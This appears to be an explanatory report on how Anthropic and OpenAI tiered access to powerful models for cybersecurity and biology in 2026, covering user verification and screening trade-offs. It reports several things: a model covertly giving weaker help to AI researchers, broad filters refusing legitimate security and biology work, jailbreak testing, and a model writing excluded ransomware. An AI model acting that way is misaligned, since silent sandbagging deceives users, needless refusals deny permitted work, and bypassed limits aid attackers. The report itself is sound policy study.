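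More powerful or permissive models would come with stricter vetting and monitoring. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves, so OpenAI proposed to reach them through security vendors and government-supported programmes. It also planned to extend access to allied countries over time. The programme for researchers resembles the framework's scheme B, while the proposal for hospitals and utilities is closer to scheme A.

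The companies' release decisions differ partly because their models do. The Next Web rates GPT-5.4-Cyber as less capable than Mythos Preview at finding flaws. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for broad release of its general models at the time, while Anthropic did not think its own were ready for Mythos Preview. Two developers using the same framework could reach these different decisions, because a more capable model calls for a smaller group of users.

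Anthropic and OpenAI also disagreed about how to choose users. Anthropic selected organisations whose failure would hurt many others, which directs scarce help to widely used software. OpenAI wanted to admit any legitimate defender who could pass its checks, which can include a skilled researcher whom no company would have thought to invite.

### One model released as two products

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards pass requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, if they concern cybersecurity or most of biology and chemistry, or if they are suspected distillation attempts. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than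 three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model like this.

Anthropic said that Fable 5 could still cause serious damage without safeguards, but that the safeguards were now robust enough for general release. As evidence, it reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around the safeguards that works on many different requests, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

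A week before the release, when it announced the larger Glasswing group, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the strong and precise safeguards it needed, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On June 9 it credited months of improvement, so the safeguards were probably nearly finished when it made the earlier statement. But it also gave up some precision. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the safeguards broader than it would like so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

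The split greatly reduces how much the restriction limits most people. In April, a programmer or accountant outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview at all. With Fable 5, users got the full model in more than 95% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. The restriction now mostly affects people who work in security, biology or chemistry and have no special access. Anthropic planned to approve some biologists for a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place, so approval in one area would not carry over to the other.

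The split also changes what protects the public. Under the April arrangement, an attacker needed to get into an approved organisation or steal its access. After June, anyone with an account could try to get past Fable 5's filters. Approved defenders keep their head start in cybersecurity after the public release if the filters work, but anyone who gets past the filters may gain much of the capability that Anthropic had limited to 200 organisations.

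Anthropic soon had to suspend both models under a US export control directive and later restored them. In October it began moving Glasswing's members into the Specialized Access tier of its verification programme, which let security teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation.

### Who gets chosen

Critics objected that Anthropic had given an advantage to companies that were already powerful. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, note that most of the original partners were large technology companies and that none were labour unions or organisations that hold AI companies to account. Scorah and Petras, who run an alliance of such organisations, argue that a cyberattack on this scale would also affect workers and elections, and that the people who study those effects had no part in the decisions.

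Schneier on Security's April essay *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argues that models like Mythos do best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the core of the Linux operating system. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness, but the defenders who know it best were mostly outside the group given access. The essay recommends structured access for academics and specialists, because fifty companies cannot replace the whole research community.

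The best argument for starting with large companies is that fixing their products benefits everyone who uses them. The 2025 framework gives an example of harm spreading the same way, the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which attackers hid malicious code in a routine update and reached 18,000 organisations. A flaw at such a supplier matters far more than the same flaw at one of its customers. Anthropic also invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access, and the June expansion brought in several of the missing industries.

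The expansion leaves open who should make these decisions. Anthropic still chose the members, and a hospital it left out had no say. The company suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to run such projects. The institute also warned in 2025 that favouring certain defenders could raise competition and antitrust problems, which it left for others to study.

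### Checking the danger from outside

Restricting a model also stops most outsiders from testing whether it is dangerous enough to restrict. Schneier on Security's essay points out that Anthropic published the model's impressive successes but not its rate of false alarms. Outside reviewers agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked, but that figure doesn't measure how often its unfiltered output was wrong. Other models that find nearly every real flaw also report convincing but imaginary ones in code that programmers have already fixed.

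Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the security company AISLE tested small, cheap open-weight models on Anthropic's showcase examples and found that they recovered much of the same analysis. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Finding a flaw in an entire operating system is much harder than recognising it in the right few lines. AISLE's result therefore shows that small models can help an attacker who already knows where to look, but not that they could replace Mythos Preview.

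Independent evidence supports Anthropic's claim about the size of the jump. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models, with significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The developer Simon Willison checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, against public records and found a recent fix in code that was indeed 27 years old.

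In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepts that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thinks restricting access is a reasonable trade-off because it gives defenders more time. He also quotes Anthropic's comparison of two models, in which Mythos Preview turned flaws in one version of Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

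Willison's other evidence is less specific to Mythos. He quotes maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who were already receiving many good AI-written reports of flaws before the launch. Those reports show that AI had become a serious tool for finding flaws, but also that people outside Glasswing already had such tools.

At the launch, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from the project and on any fixes it could disclose, but it did not commit to publishing a false-alarm rate. An essay on Schneier on Security proposes independent audits and required disclosure of overall performance figures. A developer could accept both proposals without releasing the model more widely.

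### Defenders who lack staff

Access helps an organisation little if it has no staff to use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Glasswing and OpenAI's programme both concentrate on access and on finding flaws, while many operators of critical infrastructure struggle to fix them. A hospital or power company cannot shut down its systems for every patch, so it needs help deciding which flaws matter and how to protect itself from those it cannot fix yet.

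Cost is another obstacle. By one estimate, Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models, which makes it a poor choice for constant use across a large network. A cheaper model that an organisation can afford to run every day may protect it better than the best model used occasionally.

OpenAI proposed to work through intermediaries, and Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. But Ee and Kraprayoon found that neither company had a concrete plan for using access to protect the organisations that most needed protection. They support managed access as a way to buy time, though they concede that it delays useful products, makes developers' statements harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They compare it to a Covid-19 lockdown, which helps only if people use the time to make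 and distribute vaccines.

One proposal is for governments to promote access actively, in an effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. The first task is to decide whom to help first. Governments could favour companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers, or services whose loss would do the most harm, taking recovery time into account. An electricity grid with good fail-safes might be back in hours, but a damaged water plant could take days.

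The next task is to turn models into tools that work in a particular hospital or water system. Government laboratories could build digital copies of control systems so that developers can test tools without endangering real equipment. Ee and Kraprayoon point to UPGRADE, a US government programme that is putting more than $40 million into tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, but they do not report its results. They also suggest that governments promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, because vendors have little reason to build for small and varied customers.

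Finally, someone has to install the tools and teach people to use them. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work alongside the staff of hospitals, utilities and ports, including in allied countries. But they also expect that training enough skilled people could take years, and they estimate that open-weight models lag by only about eight months. With such a short head start, most of the help that reaches small organisations will probably have to come through security companies that already serve them.

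## Sorting tasks into open, restricted and forbidden

Developers sort tasks as well as users, because even an approved user should not get the model's help with every task. A hospital's security analyst may need help studying malicious software that has infected the hospital's computers, but she does not need a tool that breaks into power stations. Developers leave some tasks open to anyone, reserve others for approved users and forbid the rest to everyone.

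### Severity, legitimate need and closeness to harm

Developers sort tasks by how bad the worst outcome could be, how much legitimate work depends on the task, and how much an attacker would still have to do to cause damage after getting the answer.

Whether a task is forbidden or only restricted depends mostly on whether people have a legitimate need to do it. Cycode, a security company that joined an earlier version of Anthropic's verification programme, described how Anthropic drew this line at the time. Anthropic prohibited activities with little or no defensive use, such as copying data out of networks in bulk and writing ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It blocked these activities and would not adjust the block. It classed tasks with clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, as "high-risk dual-use" and let approved users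 do them.

Whether a task is open or restricted depends mostly on how close its output comes to causing harm. An attacker who has an explanation of a security flaw still has most of the work to do, while one who has a finished exploit has very little left. The more severe the possible harm, the fewer people should be approved for a restricted task. Breaking into a power grid takes many of the same skills as breaking into an online shop, but a blackout can endanger lives, so a developer has reason to approve far fewer people for tasks that involve power grids.

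In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a stricter way of combining such criteria, though they sort whole AI systems instead of tasks. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it is used in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of these ratings determines the tier, so a developer could not move a powerful system into the open tier by describing it as educational.

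One autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or start other agents. A rating of 3 or 4 pushes a system towards the strictest tier even if its skills alone would not. A list of topics would miss the difference in risk between a model that writes an exploit for a user to read and one that spends two days using the exploit on a network by itself.

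Under this proposal, legitimate need does not affect a task's tier, but it does affect who gets access to the strictest tier. Toh and Jain also want an independent body to define the tiers, because developers who define their own can act quickly but nobody verifies the result. Anthropic and OpenAI currently set their own boundaries.

### The tiers in December 2026

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers. OpenAI names its tiers after its security products, Daybreak. The table shows the tasks that each company listed for each tier in early December. Malware is malicious software of any kind.

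| Tier | Main tasks | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, no approval | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Anyone |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, building ways to detect intruders, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
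| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, standard | Planning for threats, reviewing code, patching, general defensive work | Anyone |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking that patches work | Individuals and organisations |
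| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised attack tests, controlled research into vulnerabilities | Organisations |

Specialized Access, the top tier, is for teams that have permission to attack critical infrastructure, including flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other. Anthropic expects most companies that run critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, because their staff mainly protect systems. Applicants for Specialized Access have to explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews their applications together with the US government.

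An organisation's approval does not have to cover all its staff. Anthropic advises companies to give Specialized Access only to the few people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to give employees outside security work no extra access. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, so an approved user has to turn them on before making a request.

Both companies also restrict work for customers. Anthropic's approval covers an organisation's own systems, and a security firm needs a second approval to serve clients. Its staff may then use Claude and hand over finished work they have reviewed, but the client cannot prompt the model or see its raw output. OpenAI lets approved users test other people's systems with explicit permission, but forbids them to share or resell their access. It has a separate partner programme for outside customers.

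### What stays forbidden

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. OpenAI instead has a general rule that users may not compromise the secrecy, integrity or availability of a computer system with malicious intent, without authorisation, or beyond their authorisation.

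These approaches could lead to different decisions about the same job. Suppose a bank hires a firm to test its website by overloading it. Under OpenAI's rule, the bank's permission would count strongly in the firm's favour. Anthropic's list has no stated exception for a target that agrees, so the firm might have to run the test without Claude. A fixed list blocks more legitimate work than a rule based on authorisation, but the developer can apply it without knowing whether the permission is real, which it usually cannot check.

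The fixed list also applies to Anthropic's top tier. An approved team may use Claude to look for a route to a power grid's controls, but not to damage the equipment as proof that the route works.

### Five tasks in both schemes

The next table places five tasks in the two schemes. Where a company does not name a task, the entry is inferred from the company's description of the tier.

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
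|---|---|---|
| Reviewing code for flaws | Anyone | Anyone |
| Analysing malware | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Validating an exploit | Defense Access to confirm a flaw, Red Team Access to develop an exploit | Probably Daybreak Red |
| Testing a power grid | Specialized Access | Probably Daybreak Red |
| Writing ransomware for an attack | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Exploit validation is the hardest task to place. Anthropic lists "vulnerability triage and validation" under Defense Access and exploit development under Red Team Access, but the most convincing way to confirm a flaw is often to write an exploit for it. A person who hunts for flaws alone could need Red Team Access to do this and be unable to get it, because only organisations can apply. OpenAI's Blue tier covers sorting flaws and checking patches, but it also does not clearly include exploits.

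OpenAI has no separate tier for critical infrastructure. A test of a power grid would fall under the same "advanced, authorized security assessments" as a test of an office network, though OpenAI considers the intended use when it decides whom to approve.

Neither company's current description mentions ransomware by name. Anthropic's bans on extortion and mass destruction of data cover its criminal use, as does OpenAI's ban on malicious use. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue both include malware analysis, so a defender can use either to study a captured sample. The rules are unclear for a team hired to imitate a ransomware gang so that a company can practise its response. Anthropic allows Red Team users to imitate known attackers, but the older rules that Cycode described banned writing ransomware code for any purpose.

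### Newer models, higher tiers

The right tier at OpenAI also depends on which model the user wants. A user who needs fewer refusals from a recent model may need a higher tier for exactly the same task:

| OpenAI model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
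| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A malware analyst with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. If she is self-employed, she cannot apply for Daybreak Red, so she has no regular way to get fewer refusals from the newest models.

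This arrangement makes sense if the same permission is more dangerous with a stronger model. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into a test network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to breach. An attacker who obtained a Blue account would gain much more if the account included the newer model. But independent defenders, who often find flaws in open-source software, fall behind each time OpenAI releases a model.

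Anthropic, by contrast, includes Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for security work, in all three of its tiers, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. With Defense Access, the same independent analyst could use that model for defensive tasks. Anthropic therefore relies more on its filters to stop defenders from using their accounts for red-team work.

### Why Anthropic restricted most of biology

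When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it restricted biology far more widely than before and sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow block was enough, because models had become better at practical scientific work and the company was concerned that well-funded groups would seek the model's help with very dangerous research.

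Its main example was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished candidates developed by Dyno Therapeutics, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Although Anthropic had not trained them specifically for the task, the Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, predicted the results better than sophisticated AI models built for work on proteins.

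A researcher could use this skill to design a better gene therapy, but Anthropic warned that someone else could use it to design a dangerous virus. The test covers only an early step in either process. Shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, and predicting the effect of a change is easier than designing a working virus and producing it in a laboratory. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a general model had caught up with specialised tools than that the model could guide someone in making a weapon.

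In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the company's assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help they could not find elsewhere. It also explains that a narrow line is hard to draw because useful and dangerous work can share the same steps, and because a state weapons programme can present its questions as ordinary research. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

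Many biology tasks meet a high legitimate need, but under the criteria used for cybersecurity, it is uncertain how close they are to harm, and the possible harm is extreme. Anthropic restricted them because of that severity. The restriction denied researchers substantial help. Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Working with design software and no human help, the model matched or beat skilled people and produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 protein targets.

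### How biologists have gained access

Anthropic first loosened the restriction for individual projects. In July, when it offered grants for rare disease research, it said that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might qualify for exemptions.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filters for everyone. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

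Later that month, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, but it had enrolled the first participants in a programme that would give them Mythos-class models. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. The stronger model did only slightly better on this task, so an approved biologist may gain more from the relaxed safeguards than from the change of model.

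OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences research, in April. At first, it offered the model only to selected business customers doing legitimate research under strong security controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Axios also noted that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

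A second programme covers OpenAI's general models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists the purposes OpenAI may approve, including vaccine and drug development, diagnostics, public health, genomics and supervised teaching. An organisation may use its access only for the activities in its approved application, and those activities must fit its mission.

OpenAI therefore organises biology access differently from its Daybreak cybersecurity tiers, which separate defensive tasks from offensive ones. That separation often fails in biology, as the vaccine example shows, so OpenAI asks which institution is doing the work and why. This puts people without an institution at a disadvantage. An independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations.

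### A head start without a patch

The head-start argument for restricting cybersecurity tasks is weaker in biology because nobody can patch the human body against a pathogen the way a company patches software. Vaccines come closest, but they are slow to produce, and scientists may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

Suppose the flaw-month example again has 1,000 weaknesses over 12 months, but nobody can repair any of them. Open release then produces 12,000 flaw-months. A six-month restriction produces 6,000 if attackers have no other source for the tool and 12,000 if they already have one. By this measure, the restriction can never do worse than open release, because defenders can't make repairs and so lose nothing by waiting.

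But all 1,000 weaknesses remain when the restriction ends, so the seventh month is as dangerous as the first would have been under open release. A developer can plan to release a cybersecurity capability once defenders have used the delay to fix weaknesses. In biology, most of the benefit is the delay itself, so the restriction has to continue until some other protection exists, and the longer it lasts, the more research is lost.

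Most approved biologists also don't defend against attacks in the way that security teams do. A security team that repairs a widely used program leaves attackers with fewer targets. A company that develops a blood pressure drug helps patients but doesn't make a biological attack any harder, so the value of the medicine has to justify the company's access.

Part of the head-start argument still holds. OpenAI approves work on vaccines, diagnostics and other medical countermeasures, and teams that do this work earlier could shorten the response to an outbreak. Governments can also use the time. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, asks the US government to help build ways to anticipate jumps in dangerous capability. The need is likely to grow. SecureBio found that newer models keep improving at tasks such as solving problems in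 laboratory experiments and writing code for lab machines, even when it counts their refusals as failures.

A head start may achieve less than developers hope, even where patches exist. In October, six months after it started Project Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What broad lines cost

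The August update gives a rough measure of how much too broad Anthropic's first restrictions in biology were. If a narrower filter cut rerouted requests by about 85% while still covering the research that Anthropic considers dual-use, then roughly six in seven of the earlier reroutings were unnecessary by the company's own later standard. The figure counts requests rather than lost research, and many requests came from people with everyday health questions, who still got an answer from a capable model. Professional biologists, for whom each blocked request may matter more, gained the least from the update.

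Anthropic defends the broad line by saying that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. On that view, biologists faced restrictions so that programmers and other users could have the model sooner, and the restrictions on professional research continued after the August update.

A restriction that lowers a model's score on a general test of scientific work by less than one percentage point can still block most of a virologist's work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable scored 74.6% on such a test and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

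In medicine, the benefits of AI are slow to arrive even without restrictions. Axios reported in April that only a few drugs discovered or designed with AI had reached clinical trials, and that no drug developed entirely this way had completed the last stage before approval. A few months without the best model may therefore matter less to a drug company than to a security team during an attack.

The evidence that developers sort some tasks wrongly is more direct for security teams, because Campbell et al. and Saebo et al. both counted refusals of legitimate or lower-risk work. Neither study measured how much damage the refusals caused, though Hugging Face's investigation shows that they can delay the response to a real intrusion.

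Approval reduces this problem but doesn't end it. Anthropic warns members of its programme that Claude may still block work their tier allows, and OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red. In biology, OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

Researchers have complained about both how much developers restrict and how they decide what to restrict. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would send questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model.

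A restriction that users could not see drew an even stronger reaction. Anthropic wrote in Fable 5's system card that the model would, without telling them, give less effective help to people developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry". Researchers who get a visible refusal can use another model or apply for access, but if the model deliberately weakens its answer, they may trust it and draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop that category of refusals altogether.

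## Verifying who the user is and what they may do

After deciding what each tier permits, a developer has to decide which applicants to admit. Anthropic publishes a list of what applicants should have ready, with different requirements for individuals, companies that test their own systems, firms that test other people's systems, and government teams. It asks for more evidence for more dangerous tasks.

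### Four applications to Anthropic

An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software needs a paid Claude account and can apply only for Defense Access, the tier for defensive work. She shows a passport, driver's license or national identity card through Anthropic's online portal and may have to take a live selfie. She then describes her work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

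In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) describes applying in September, shortly before Anthropic introduced the tiers. He showed his ID, filled in a form about his work and listed his blog and public profiles as evidence. Anthropic now advises applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, because a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

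A bank whose staff attack its own systems needs Red Team Access. One administrator applies for the whole organisation, giving her own photo ID and the bank's legal name, address and registration number. The bank then has to supply:

- proof of a security programme, such as the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an outside assessment of how it protects information), or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months
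- the testing team's name, leader and approximate size
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of skill, which can be professional certificates, published research or an internal test report with the sensitive details removed

The bank must also attest that it runs background checks and has certain technical protections. If it operates critical infrastructure, it also provides its listing in the sector's registry.

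A firm that tests other companies' systems can meet the evidence requirement with one item in its own name. This could be accreditation from a body such as CREST, which assesses testing firms, or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities for finding a flaw. A small firm without such evidence needs four things instead: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Like the bank, it must attest to background checks and technical protections.

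To serve clients, the firm applies separately for a second approval, explaining how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. Anthropic aims to review the application in about a week.

A government testing team supplies the same details about its members, evidence of skill and confirmation of advance approval as the bank, but it does not have to prove that its agency has a security programme.

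Anthropic aims to review all Red Team applications within two weeks, but warns that high demand is slowing reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Meeting the listed criteria does not guarantee approval. In October, Anthropic wrote that it also considers who the work is ultimately for and whether someone could divert the capabilities to another use.

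### How OpenAI's process differs

OpenAI launched its programme in February with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people willing to do more to show they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

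OpenAI has separate application routes for individuals, companies and governments, but its help pages are less specific than Anthropic's about the evidence applicants need. A company may have to describe its cybersecurity capabilities and the work it wants to do. OpenAI then considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security for others, so an honest applicant could still have a weak case.

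Individuals must be at least 18. They also need an eligible paid plan and a physical security key, a small device used to log in, before OpenAI will start the identity check. OpenAI gives no target time for the whole review. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic, by contrast, invites people to contact it if they have used up their attempts at its identity check.

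After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and told their owners to apply again. It did not promise to restore their access.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | The applicant is the person on the document | Skill, employer and intentions |
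| Business registration | The company legally exists | Who controls it and what work it does |
| Professional certificate | The holder has passed a test of skill | How the holder will use that skill |
| Credit for reporting a flaw | The applicant has found at least one real flaw | What the applicant does with other flaws |
| Security audit | The organisation has protective procedures | Whether the testing team follows them |
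| Redacted contract or test report | The team has probably done at least one job | Whether its other jobs had permission |
| Confirmation of advance approval | The organisation promises to get permission | Whether permission exists for a given target |

Evidence of skill helps show that an applicant works in security, but it is little help in judging intent. A malicious applicant with a certificate in breaking into networks is more dangerous than one without. Evidence of past conduct is more useful, especially from an accrediting body that can expel members who break its rules.

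Companies that export AI chips also have to judge how buyers will use their products. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), their main tool before a sale is to compare the customer's declared use with its actual business. An AI developer could likewise question why a marketing agency wants to write exploits. This check could miss a dishonest employee of a real security testing firm, because the employee's declared use would fit the firm's business.

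None of this evidence shows whether a team may attack a particular system. For example, an online shop might hire a firm to test its website, which sends customers to another company's payment service. The shop cannot give the firm permission to attack that service, however good the firm's reputation.

In its list, Anthropic doesn't ask the bank or the government team to submit the approvals for their tests. It doesn't even ask testing firms for the confirmation of advance approval, though the tier covers only authorised tests. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the permission they have. Either company could require a signed permission naming the target before every test, but it would then have to check that the signer had authority over the target, and a team responding to an urgent flaw would have to wait.

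A developer can also limit what an approval covers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's framework for differential access, suggests granting access only until a specific job is finished, such as finding and patching the unknown flaws in one piece of software. The developer would then know which requests to expect.

### A worked example of screening

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are malicious, and screening rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. It turns away 90 malicious and 990 legitimate applicants, and admits 10 malicious and 8,910 legitimate ones.

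Screening lowers the share of malicious users from 1% of applicants to about 0.11% of those admitted. But 11 of every 12 people turned away are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

Whether 0.11% is acceptable depends on how much damage one user can do. Suppose each legitimate user prevents $10,000 of damage a year. Together they prevent $89.1 million, so the programme does more harm than good if the ten malicious users cause more damage than that in a year. One of them could cause that much alone by shutting down a large company for a few weeks.

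A small chance of something much worse can also be dangerous. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

A developer can make screening stricter, but stricter screening usually rejects more honest people too. The next table adds a looser and a stricter screen, again with invented rates.

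| | Looser | Original | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious applicants rejected | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| Legitimate applicants rejected | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Malicious users admitted | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate users admitted | 9,603 | 8,910 | 5,940 |
| Legitimate applicants turned away | 297 | 990 | 3,960 |

Moving from the looser screen to the original one keeps out 20 more attackers and 693 more honest users, or about 35 honest users for each attacker. Moving from the original to the stricter screen keeps out 9 more attackers and 2,970 more honest users, or 330 for each attacker. If each honest user would prevent $10,000 of damage, the stricter screen is worthwhile only if an average attacker would cause more than $3.3 million of damage. A developer therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence from people who want to test power grids than from people who want to analyse malware.

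Letting rejected applicants reapply admits more honest users, but also more malicious ones. If everyone rejected by the original screen reapplies and the screen makes the same proportion of errors, it admits 891 of the 990 honest applicants and 9 of the 90 malicious ones, which brings the total number of malicious users to 19. In practice, the two attempts would not be independent, because an honest person without a passport would fail again for the same reason, while an attacker might learn from the first attempt what evidence to forge.

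The example also treats all attackers as equally likely to get through. In practice, screening probably stops careless criminals more often than well-funded attackers. An intelligence service could register a company, wait a year and employ two certified testers, so the ten attackers who pass may be more dangerous than the 90 who fail. A developer would also find it hard to measure its error rates, because it may never learn that an approved user was an attacker or that someone it rejected was honest.

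### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Banks have screened customers for decades through know-your-customer checks, which governments introduced to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes extending these checks to companies that rent out large amounts of computing power for training AI. Customers would have to prove their identity, document their projects and show that they follow safety rules.

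One security researcher's blog post, *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), compares Anthropic's verification programme with the three parts of a bank's checks:

- **Identification.** A bank confirms who the customer is before opening an account. Anthropic likewise ties security work to a verified identity.
- **Due diligence.** A bank works out what a customer normally does, so that unusual activity stands out. The post likens this to Anthropic's blocking of suspicious requests.
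- **Enhanced due diligence.** A bank examines riskier customers more closely and keeps watching them. Anthropic gives offensive security work an additional review.

The comparison is weakest for due diligence, because a filter that blocks exploits for everyone does not check whether a customer's behaviour is normal for that customer. A better starting point would be the description of their work that applicants give Anthropic, since the company could compare later requests with it.

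Anthropic approved the researcher within a few days in April, when the programme had a single level, and the researcher did not find the identity check very robust. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for the researcher, although the approval excluded it. A user who passes the check can therefore still get help with forbidden work. The quick approval doesn't show that Anthropic would have admitted a criminal, because the researcher was a legitimate applicant.

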